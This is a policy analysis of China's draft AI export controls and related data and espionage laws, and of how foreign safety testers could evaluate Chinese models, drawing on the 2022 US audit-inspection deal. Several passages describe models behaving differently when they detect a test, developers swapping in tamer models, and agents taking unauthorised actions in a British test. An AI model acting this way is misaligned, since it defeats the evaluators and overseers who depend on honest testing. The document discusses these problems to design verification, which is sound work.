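The ranking condition is harder to apply. A smaller model could need a licence in March but not in September if competitors overtook it. An unreleased model does not appear on public rankings, so its developer would have to guess where it would rank or argue that the condition does not apply.

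*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), published by the Chinese magazine South Reviews, lists three models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. These are Rong's judgements, since the ministry has named no models.

Other entries on the draft list depend on a model's training data or its use:

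| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service | Licence |
| Agent technology that reliably splits a task into 20 or more steps, or coordinates 60 or more agents | Licence |
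| AI-assisted search for software vulnerabilities | Licence |

The public had until 15 November to comment. Token Runner found no final list on the ministry's pages on 28 October. The ministries took about a year to turn an earlier draft, of 30 December 2022, into the catalogue of December 2023. The next revision went out for comment on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and became final about six months later, on 15 July, with the Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement on the Adjustment of the "Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted* (2025). If the AI entries take as long as these revisions did, they would become final between spring and autumn 2027.

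### What needs no licence, and what gets one easily

On the day the draft came out, the ministry's spokesperson said the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). A company does not export a restricted model's technology by letting foreigners use the model through an API, app, website or online software service, or by putting a lightweight version on a customer's device. It does export the technology if it installs the full model on a customer's servers abroad.

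The announcement also excludes AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so the draft would not affect CAISI's tests of weights it has downloaded. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry says such exports will go through more or less as soon as the company reports them. The company still has to report, so officials learn of a release before foreigners can download it.

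Automatic licences and similar measures would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad, and overseas chip production. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with exports needed for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making.

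Safety evaluation has no exemption of its own and is not among the eased cases listed in the ministry's full answers, which the financial website 金融界 reprinted as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", so officials could add evaluation without contradicting themselves. A developer could also present a test as joint research or standards work. Somewhat encouragingly, the spokesperson said that China wants to work with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI technology and loss of control over it. But the answers give companies no certainty that they may send weights to a foreign tester.

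### The registration duty already in force

Since 16 October a company has had to register on the commerce ministry's website before it exports anything on the draft list, and exports already under way are included. The duty applies when the company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. The company must state the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the technology's purpose and the export's approximate value. Companies decide for themselves whether they need to register.

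Two leading developers, MiniMax and DeepSeek, completed technology export registration with the Ministry of Commerce within about a week. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of several models, some already released and others forthcoming, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The source for DeepSeek is *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which reported that both companies had registered and gone ahead with their releases.

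Registration is not a licence, although *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, calls it an "approval". Nothing in the announcement requires officials to assess a model before they accept the form. MiniMax's statement shows that companies can register a model before releasing it, so the ministry now receives notice of some future models, including any that are exempt from generative AI filing.

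### Data, secrecy and espionage

Even with an export licence, a foreign evaluator would be subject to China's other laws on information. These laws matter most when the evaluator wants to see training data or internal documents, or to visit the developer's offices.

The Data Security Law of 2021 sorts data by its importance to the state. The most sensitive category, core data, covers national security, the lifelines of the economy, and major public interests. Important data comes below it, and a company may send it abroad only after a security assessment by the CAC. The CAC narrowed this requirement in March 2024, so companies need not treat data as important unless the authorities have notified them or published a designation. The new rules also exempt data that comes from academic cooperation, international trade, and certain other activities, if it contains no personal information or important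 data.

Article 36 of the same law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious.

Whether Article 36 applies to an evaluator depends on what counts as law enforcement, which the law does not define. The Chinese term, *zhifa*, commonly covers administrative regulators as well as the police. The European Union's AI Office can fine developers, so it would probably count. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such powers and probably would not. CAISI is a harder case because it does not enforce rules itself but belongs to the department that enforces American export controls. An international body would have a good argument that it is not covered,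 at least until it passed its data to a government that wanted to punish the company.

The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Most consumer chatbots would contain no state secrets, but a developer that also works for the military or the police might hold some. If it is unclear whether something is secret, the national or provincial secrecy authorities decide. An evaluator could ask the company to get a ruling before a visit, although the request would draw officials' attention to the material.

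The Counter-Espionage Law carries the greatest personal risk. Since its 2023 revision, it has covered documents and data that relate to "national security and interests", even if they are not classified as secret. Spying includes stealing, buying or illegally supplying such material. A company's permission might not protect an inspector if the company had no authority to grant it. Foreign firms have reason to take the risk seriously, because in March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence company, and detained five Chinese employees.

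### One model, three ways to test it

Suppose a Chinese company has built an unreleased, closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters and is willing to let an international body test it for hacking skills. Suppose also that the company used no core or important data in training, and that the ministries have adopted the draft list unchanged.

**By API.** The company would need no technology export licence if the ministry applied its spokesperson's answer to evaluators as well as customers. It would not need a generative AI filing either, because it would not be offering the model to the mainland public. The test questions and answers would normally contain no personal information or important data, so the company could probably send them abroad without a CAC assessment.

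The rules are less clear if testers want more access than a customer gets, such as a version of the model without its refusals or the ability to train it further through the API. The spokesperson was describing commercial services, and officials could decide that this kind of access transfers technology.

A 2021 Chinese regulation also forbids giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If the model found a new flaw during the test and described it to the foreign tester, the company might have broken this rule. The draft's ban on malicious-code technology raises a similar concern. However, the ministry also said that the controls do not cover products made with a listed technology, and attack code written by a model might count as such a product. The testers could avoid most of these problems by using only flaws that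 are already public, but they would learn less about whether the model can find new ones.

If the weights went abroad, the company would need a licence from the commerce ministry, which reviews applications with the science ministry, because the model is above the parameter threshold. Under China's regulations on technology trade, officials have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, they issue a letter of intent, and only then may the company negotiate the substance of a contract with the foreign side. After the company submits the signed contract, officials have another 15 working days to grant the licence. The two official stages could take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations, and some developers would want to release the model sooner.

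The company might get an automatic licence by keeping the weights on its own cloud servers abroad and letting the testers work there. The ministry gave "overseas self-owned cloud" as an example of a relatively controllable risk. It did not explain whether servers rented from Amazon would qualify, or whether the company could let outsiders run the weights directly. The arrangement would still be a useful compromise, since the testers could examine the model closely without taking a copy.

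The Data Security Law adds further uncertainty because it defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which read literally includes model weights. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so officials could also treat a set of weights as containing personal information. The March 2024 rules do not settle how weights should be treated.

If the company had used core data, the draft would turn the licence requirement into a ban. The testers would have no way to check whether the company had used such data, so a company that did not want to be tested could simply claim that it had. As worded, however, the draft covers only models that are trained on core data and then offered as a service, and this model has not been offered to anyone. Officials would be unlikely to let a developer use that gap to send the weights abroad.

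If foreign testers worked on site in China and never took the model out of the country, the company could reasonably argue that it was exporting nothing. The argument would weaken if they went home with detailed knowledge of how the company trains its models, because China's technology trade regulations cover the transfer of technical secrets and technical services. It would fail for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. The existing catalogue leaves those to the export control system, and China's Export Control Law covers supplying a controlled item to a foreigner even if the item stays in China.

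Access to training records would raise the most questions about data. A company needs a CAC assessment before exporting personal information on more than a million people, and a large collection of web pages could easily cover that many. The CAC also treats letting someone abroad view data stored in China as an export. Inspectors would avoid that problem by reading the records in the company's offices and leaving them there, but they would then be more exposed to the secrecy and espionage laws. A private non-profit group would also have to find a Chinese partner organisation and file its visit with the police under the law on foreign non-governmental organisations.

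No Chinese law gives a foreign or international body the right to such a visit. The company could invite the testers, but it could not promise that the state security authorities would see their questions as innocent. An agreement between governments could name the inspectors, list the records they may see and specify which Chinese authority had cleared them. Without such an agreement, the API is the only practical choice for most testers.

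### A closed door or a licensing office

The draft can be read as an attempt to close Chinese models to outsiders. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to competing with Washington. Rong describes a new phase in which "technological sovereignty" comes first. Policy has changed direction since December 2022, when the same ministries proposed to delete 32 entries from the catalogue and add seven.

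But the controls seem to be aimed mainly at buyers. Rong traces them partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and agreed to sell itself to Meta in December 2025 for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. Registration is required for a sale, a licence or a change of control, and these terms describe that kind of deal much better than they describe a safety test.

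The October draft is also milder than the controls under discussion that summer. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* described possible limits on foreign access to both closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. Yuyuan Tantian, citing two lawyers who took part in the discussions, attributes some of the changes between drafts to companies' objections. The United States tried something similar with its AI Diffusion Framework (2025), which would have required licences to export the closed weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew the framework within months.

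The other reading is that China is building an office that could license access for evaluators. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the state-run Global Times, analysts stressed that companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules. This reading fits the text better for ordinary commercial models. Under the draft, a company that wants to send weights to a foreign tester would know which ministry to ask and how long the answer should take, whereas previously it would have had to work out for itself whether anyone objected.

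Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing a model's safety takes far fewer resources than training one, so many research institutes and government departments could do it, and that risk assessments must be open to independent verification. Both points support outside testing, although Yuyuan Tantian was defending China's ability to set its own rules and did not propose inviting foreigners to test closed models. A foreign body could still cite them to Chinese officials.

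Licensing also gives officials a veto, and the draft does not limit their grounds for using it. Rong sees the list as a bargaining chip for international talks on AI governance. If that is right, Beijing may prefer to grant evaluators access as part of a wider deal rather than one application at a time. The commerce ministry would decide whether the weights could leave China, but it has little to do with the CAC, which knows the models best. The CAC would hold the test results and decide on data transfers, and a permit from one agency would not bind the other.

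A developer could find out more about the ministry's attitude before the final list is issued by writing "safety evaluation" in the space the registration form already has for the purpose of an export.

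## How China came to admit US inspectors of its audit firms

For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept American inspectors away from the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2022 they let the inspectors in. The dispute had much in common with the one over AI models. China already had its own regulator and objected to foreign inspection on grounds of sovereignty and secrecy.

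The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that Congress created in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board and accept inspections, wherever the firm is based. The inspectors read the auditor's working papers, the file of evidence behind an audit, and judge whether the auditor did enough work to support its opinion. They don't redo the audit. Their main Chinese counterpart is the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which shares oversight of auditors with the finance ministry.

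### The refusal and its legal basis

Most countries reached agreements with the US regulators after 2002, but China remained an outlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). In 2009 the CSRC issued rules requiring foreign regulators either to let Chinese regulators lead any on-site inspection or to rely on their findings. A stricter securities law took effect in March 2020. Its Article 177 bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China, and bars anyone from sending abroad documents about securities business without official consent.

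Beijing said it refused because the papers contained state secrets. That was plausible for a state oil company, whose auditor might hold survey data or government contracts, but much less so for a coffee shop chain. The refusal was also never absolute. The South China Morning Post's *China’s securities regulator signals willingness to work with US over audit inspections* pointed out that the same article of the securities law directs the CSRC to set up ways of working with foreign regulators.

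The two sides mostly argued about what such cooperation would involve. Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* quotes the board's complaint that Chinese authorities insisted on having a cooperative agreement first and on reviewing working papers before the inspectors saw them. The board did not object to agreements as such, since it had signed them with more than 20 foreign authorities, some with similar laws. In a reply published by China's State Council, the CSRC said that the report did not reflect China's efforts objectively and that China had several times proposed joint inspections. But joint inspections would have given Chinese officials a say in the work, and American law requires the board to be able to inspect "completely".

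### The threat of delisting

In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had invented about 2.2 billion yuan of sales. That December the US *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* became law. Under the act, the board determines whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms there. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, identifies the listed companies that use those auditors. If a company is identified three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its shares. The company can return by hiring an auditor that the board has inspected, but if it is identified again, the second ban lasts at least five years.

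The companies would be penalized for their government's position. An audit firm might want to open its files, but it could not protect its clients from the penalty if Chinese officials forbade access. A company could look for another auditor, but most of the audit work would still have to take place in China.

On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) determined that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 firms there had signed audit reports for 191 public companies, worth about $1.9 trillion together. That figure includes shares traded outside the United States, so it overstates what investors could have lost from a US ban. A ban could take effect in 2024 at the earliest, or in 2023 if Congress passed a pending bill.

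In March 2022, after US-listed Chinese shares fell steeply, a State Council committee promised a concrete plan for cooperation on auditing. On 2 April the CSRC proposed revising its 2009 rules to drop the requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections. The draft instead emphasised the CSRC's cooperation with foreign regulators, as Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) noted. The old requirement formally remained in force until the final version took effect on 31 March 2023, after the first inspections had ended.

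### The terms of August 2022

The two sides signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022 and described it separately. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, set the descriptions side by side, and they differ noticeably:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of firms and audits | The PCAOB alone, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides communicate in advance |
| Working papers | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and pass them on |
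| Interviews | Direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |

Both accounts can be true. The board could choose a firm alone and then tell the CSRC, which would have to fetch the files. Inspectors could question an auditor directly with a Chinese official in the room. The real compromise was over the working papers. Chinese officials could have read them before the inspectors did, which is close to what they had demanded, but they could not hold anything back. CSRC officials told China Daily (2022) that passing the papers through the Chinese side was a feasible way to protect information.

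In Gensler (2022), *SEC Statement on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations of Audit Firms*, the SEC's chairman explained that inspectors would see everything without redactions, but could view but not copy certain items, such as information that identified individuals. The board had accepted the same restriction in some other countries.

The agreement applied equally to both sides, so Chinese regulators gained the right to inspect audit firms in the United States. This was a small concession for Washington, because hardly any American companies list in China. According to a Xinhua report in Xinmin Evening News (2022), each side also promised full assistance "to the extent the law permits", which left Beijing some room to refuse later requests.

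### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

To test whether China would keep to the agreement, the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December, they inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They chose audits of the kinds that Chinese authorities had previously put off limits, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

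The US inspectors started with five audits and later added three. They added one of these because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork, so the Chinese side could not have prepared for it long in advance. The inspectors read thousands of pages on site. They also asked for two batches of documents to take away, one halfway through and one at the end, and the Chinese authorities delivered both on time.

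The CSRC had a large practical role. In April, four months before the agreement, it started helping with document requests for three investigations. On 22 August the board gave it a list of witnesses, and the CSRC arranged for them to appear on the dates the board had proposed. The last scheduled testimony ended on 11 November.

On 15 December the PCAOB found that it had had complete access and withdrew its 2021 determination. It could not be certain that nobody had removed a page from a file as it passed through the CSRC. But American rules specified what an audit file must contain and required firms to close it within 45 days of releasing their report, and the inspectors could ask the people who wrote it about anything missing. Although eight audits is a small sample, the findings make it unlikely that the inspectors saw only tidied-up files. The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all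 four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. In those seven audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

### What moved Beijing

The PCAOB credits the 2020 law, and the timing supports this. China had refused for over a decade, then agreed twenty months after Congress passed the law and eight months after the board made its determination. The CSRC could fairly answer that it had been offering cooperation for years. But it had offered only joint inspections, and it dropped its demand to lead inspections only once companies faced a deadline.

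The threat worked because Beijing wanted to keep the listings. Xinhua counted more than 280 Chinese companies on US exchanges in August 2022 and described open channels for listing abroad as good for both countries. A ban would have hurt private technology companies and their investors when the Chinese economy was already weak.

Beijing valued some listings less. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. *China Authorities Reported Giving Instructions to State-Owned Firms* (Caproasia, February 2023) repeats a report that officials had told state-owned companies to stop using the four big international accounting networks. If that report is right, Beijing was reducing what foreign inspectors could learn in future while honouring the agreement.

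The existence of a domestic regulator helps to explain the form of the agreement, but not why China changed its position, since the CSRC existed throughout the years of refusal. Officials could present the inspections as cooperation between two regulators, and Article 177 could stay unchanged because the CSRC could give the consent it requires. Without a competent Chinese body to find files and summon witnesses, the board would have had to send Americans into mainland offices on their own authority, which Beijing would probably have refused almost regardless of the consequences.

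This suggests that the CAC could make outside review of AI easier to arrange once Beijing decided to allow it, but the filing regime gives Beijing no particular reason to do so.

### The agreement in 2025 and 2026

US inspectors have kept their access. In December 2022, Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two, which made any new obstruction riskier for China. In November 2023, the PCAOB fined the PwC firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million over staff cheating on training tests. The December 2025 version of its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no determination in effect, and the board must reconsider at least once a year whether to issue one. Its 2026 budget kept inspections in China and Hong Kong at their existing level.

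In October 2026 Demetrios Logothetis became the first head of the PCAOB to visit mainland China, where he spent four days. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that he watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the chairman of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. So the inspectors now work on the mainland, which they did not do for the 2022 test.

The agreement is under strain again, this time from the American side. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) noted that Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the arrangement. In July two Republican lawmakers had asked the SEC to restrict access to American capital markets for Chinese companies with alleged military links, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026). The restriction they proposed would apply whether or not inspectors can see the companies' audits.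 If Washington removes companies whose auditors have cooperated, Beijing has less reason to keep cooperating.

### Where AI models differ

No American law offers Chinese AI developers a comparable bargain. Under the 2020 law, companies kept their listings during a grace period, and Beijing could prevent delisting by admitting inspectors. Washington removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies without offering to readmit it if China accepted testing. The United States could instead allow Chinese models into government procurement or American cloud services only while Beijing allowed tests before release. That would have less force than delisting, because MiniMax and Z.ai both went public in Hong Kong and don't depend on a New York listing, and a ban could not stop people from running weights they had already downloaded.

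A leak of model weights would also do more harm than a leak of audit files. An audit file covers a past financial year, and leaking it might embarrass the company or expose a customer, but nobody could use it to build a rival business quickly. Someone who copied a model's weights would have the whole product and, if the model were good at hacking, a weapon. Part of the view-only procedure could still be used for models if testers worked on the developer's own machines. In 2022 the board also insisted on the transfer of complete documents, but transferring weights in the same way would expose them to theft.

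Military links make refusal more likely. *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (House Select Committee on the CCP, November 2026) reports one such refusal, although American inspectors have long checked drug trials abroad. State-owned companies with sensitive audit files could delist from New York exchanges, and the audit agreement survived without them. But an AI agreement that left out the models with the most military value would miss many of the most important ones.

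Audit inspectors also had a settled method, since accountants had agreed for decades on what a working paper is. The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, so it was asking China to accept what other countries already accepted. AI testers have no equivalent of the closed audit file, because developers keep changing their models. The US government also cannot point to dozens of governments that already let foreign inspectors into their AI companies.

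Chinese developers have so far been wary of requests much smaller than inspection. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported that leading technology companies declined to meet advisers to the US Congress who visited China that summer. The advisers arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models, so the refusal may reflect that dispute more than the companies' views on inspection.

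China insisted on equal treatment in 2022 and would surely do so again in an agreement on AI. That would mean letting Chinese officials test unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, a far larger concession than the United States made in 2022.

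## China in joint AI testing and in the 2026 talks with the United States

China and the United States have announced no agreement to test each other's AI models. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, but it is unclear whether they did. China has an organisation that deals with foreign AI safety institutes but tests no models itself.

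### The association that represents China

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park in England. These are government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI and test models for them. China attended the summit and signed its declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. China's counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris.

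The association's Chinese name means "network", which is a better description. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), it brings together universities, government-backed research centres and research groups under the industry ministry. Tsinghua University in Beijing is at the centre and provides the association's address and phone number. The best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently been competing to become the national institute, and forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose one.

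None of the CnAISDA members that Singer and colleagues discuss belongs to the CAC. A foreign institute that approaches CnAISDA therefore reaches people who know a great deal about catastrophic risks and have good political connections but don't run the filing system. They could arrange a meeting with a Chinese developer but could not order it to open a test account, and they have no obvious right to see the results of officials' tests of its models.

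In June 2025 the association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test models independently. Four months later, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It had gained no testing duties by then. An official of the state planning commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, but its exact relationship with the government remained ambiguous.

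Its founding document is more ambitious, calling for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe and for safety institutes around the world to coordinate directly with one another as well as through the United Nations. Singer and colleagues considered this willingness to work outside the UN significant because Beijing usually prefers to discuss AI within it.

### What its members test

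Several members of CnAISDA test models, and some of their work resembles foreign testing much more closely than the CAC's filing tests do. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models and used it to evaluate Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software that the British institute had developed, although the Chinese and British governments had not yet agreed to share anything.

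The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAICT published the results in November 2025, and Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised them. The institute rated two of the models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In tests where people without expertise described a program in words, they obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. About 9.5 per cent of outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of the more sophisticated malicious prompts.

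These figures, from a Chinese state institute, are nearly as unflattering as some of CAISI's. A foreign tester who reports that a Chinese model will write malware would therefore be making the kind of claim that Chinese officials have already allowed in print. CAICT also acknowledged that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods but cover different subjects, with foreign testers concentrating on frontier risks and Chinese ones on compliance with domestic laws and values.

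The institutes also rank the dangers differently. CAICT gave loss of control over a very advanced AI a "medium-low" priority because it thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. Its 58-page report did not discuss biological or nuclear weapons. For an American or British institute that wanted a joint test, hacking would probably be the easiest subject to agree on, because both sides already have methods and published results. Chinese researchers have built their own hacking tests, including PACEbench, in which a model must find the vulnerable machines in a network and then get past real defences.

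Some of these members are awkward partners for the United States. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars Americans from trading with listed organisations or transferring technology to them. Elmgren and colleagues note that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, offers testing services to the military industry, which is unlikely to reassure American security officials.

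### Joint tests by other countries

The international network of AI safety institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024, three months before CnAISDA existed. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China.

In the network's joint tests, several institutes put the same kinds of questions to the same models and then compare their methods and scores. In one exercise, published in 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, which they tested without China's help. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automated graders did not always agree with human ones. The exercise was mainly meant to improve the testing methods. Participants do not have to give each other access to their own countries' laboratories, so China could join such a test without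 letting foreign inspectors into Chinese companies.

A Chinese-hosted report said in November 2025 that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border evaluations of frontier models. This suggests that China was still not taking part, though the criticism concerned developing countries as much as China.

China has been more willing to join scientific and UN-linked work. Three prominent Chinese scientists helped oversee the first International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China also co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit chemical plants in member states, including China. A Chinese government white paper mentions the workshop. According to AI Safety in China, the white paper is probably the first document the central government has issued directly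 that highlights the risk of combining AI with dual-use chemicals.

### Sovereignty and shared evaluation in official texts

China set out its basic position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It called on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and obey local laws when supplying AI products abroad, and it opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. It also called for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace.

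The passage on sovereignty is about companies that sell AI and does not address who may inspect a model. Chinese officials could extend the principle to require inspectors to obey local law too. But a foreign negotiator could quote the same document in favour of testing, provided that the arrangement is open to many countries and does not appear to be run by the United States.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is meant to be open in that way. Premier Li Qiang announced China's support for creating it in July 2025, with a provisional base in Shanghai. Elmgren and colleagues saw the project as part of diplomacy that puts spreading AI ahead of making it safe. The commerce ministry's offer of easier exports to members supports that view, since it does not mention inspection. But TC260's Framework 3.0 proposes using the organisation for safety governance, so members could still decide to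 give it testers.

The report that complained about the small group of countries goes much further towards shared evaluation. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, an annual Chinese forum on internet policy, published it in November 2025. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 experts contributed. They proposed three things under the umbrella of the UN:

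- agreement on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, with joint limits on AI in areas such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons;
- early warning across borders, supported by shared evaluation tools and testing platforms;
- emergency procedures for use when testers find a catastrophic risk, including the suspension of dangerous experiments and a halt to a model's deployment.

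The CAC, which runs the filing system, organises the conference, so this is its closest known connection to proposals for international testing. Zeng is a second connection because he is also a leading figure in CnAISDA.

Shared tools would not necessarily give anyone access to another country's models. Each government could run the same test on its own companies' models and report the score, and the others would have to trust that it had tested the right model and reported honestly. The emergency procedures would require much more disclosure, because someone outside the country would need enough evidence to ask for a halt.

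It is unclear how far the CAC itself agrees. AI Safety in China said the report could influence the agency's views, but noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety.

### Verification before trust

In August 2026 Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua, made the clearest Chinese argument for outside testing. She works at the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying was leading in 2025. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that governments are wrong to try to rebuild trust before they cooperate. Washington and Moscow did not trust each other during the Cold War, but they could limit weapons because they had seismic monitors, satellites and on-site inspections.

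She proposes that third parties use repeatable tests to examine a model's most worrying abilities before its release, including writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people. After release, systems could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography would let a developer prove such facts to outsiders without revealing the model's weights or data.

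Dong does not describe a particular design, but one known approach works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number.
2. The testers send a question.
3. The developer returns the model's answer with a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it.
4. The testers check the proof, which tells them nothing else about the weights.

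The proofs would remove one weakness of tests over an API, because the developer could not secretly switch to a tamer model partway through. They would not show that the tested model is the one the developer uses internally or sells to the army. Inspectors would need some way to check what runs in the data centres to establish that. Producing the proofs also takes far more computing power than running the model. Testers who wanted a version without refusals would still have to ask the developer to make one.

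Dong also expects governments to keep arguing over where the red lines lie and where the test data come from. Models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so she wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. She thinks a single certificate would not be enough. That is also a problem for the filing system, which mostly tests a model once.

She also accuses Washington of mixing safety with commercial interest. Her example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which only selected institutions could use at first. She says the judgement that it was dangerous relied mainly on standards American institutions had written for American products, and that outsiders could not tell who had assessed the model. In her view, access followed geopolitical alignment more closely than safety records. She accepts that the risks are real but argues that terms such as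 "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy.

Dong's complaint about secrecy is fair, though it applies at least as much to the CAC, which publishes neither its questions nor its results. Her charge that such evaluations serve American companies is weaker. She begins with a British test in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions, an unflattering result for both companies. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. But some of CAISI's test tasks are unpublished, so Chinese researchers cannot repeat those tests. If the two countries wrote the secret tasks together, both could check them, although each would have to trust the other not to pass them to its own developers.

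Dong doesn't say who the third parties should be or whether a foreign government could be one. But she calls for checks that are independent of the developer and designed jointly by rivals, and she cites on-site inspection as a model. It is therefore hard to read her as defending an exclusive Chinese right to test. She is a university scholar, and there is no sign that the government has adopted her plan.

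### Objections in Beijing and Washington

Chinese officials have objected strongly to American proposals on AI, but the objections on record in these exchanges are not about inspection. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that called for slowing AI development, keeping advanced chips from China and cooperating with it on safety. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook full of measures to contain China. Neither the ministry nor the newspaper took a position on outside inspection.

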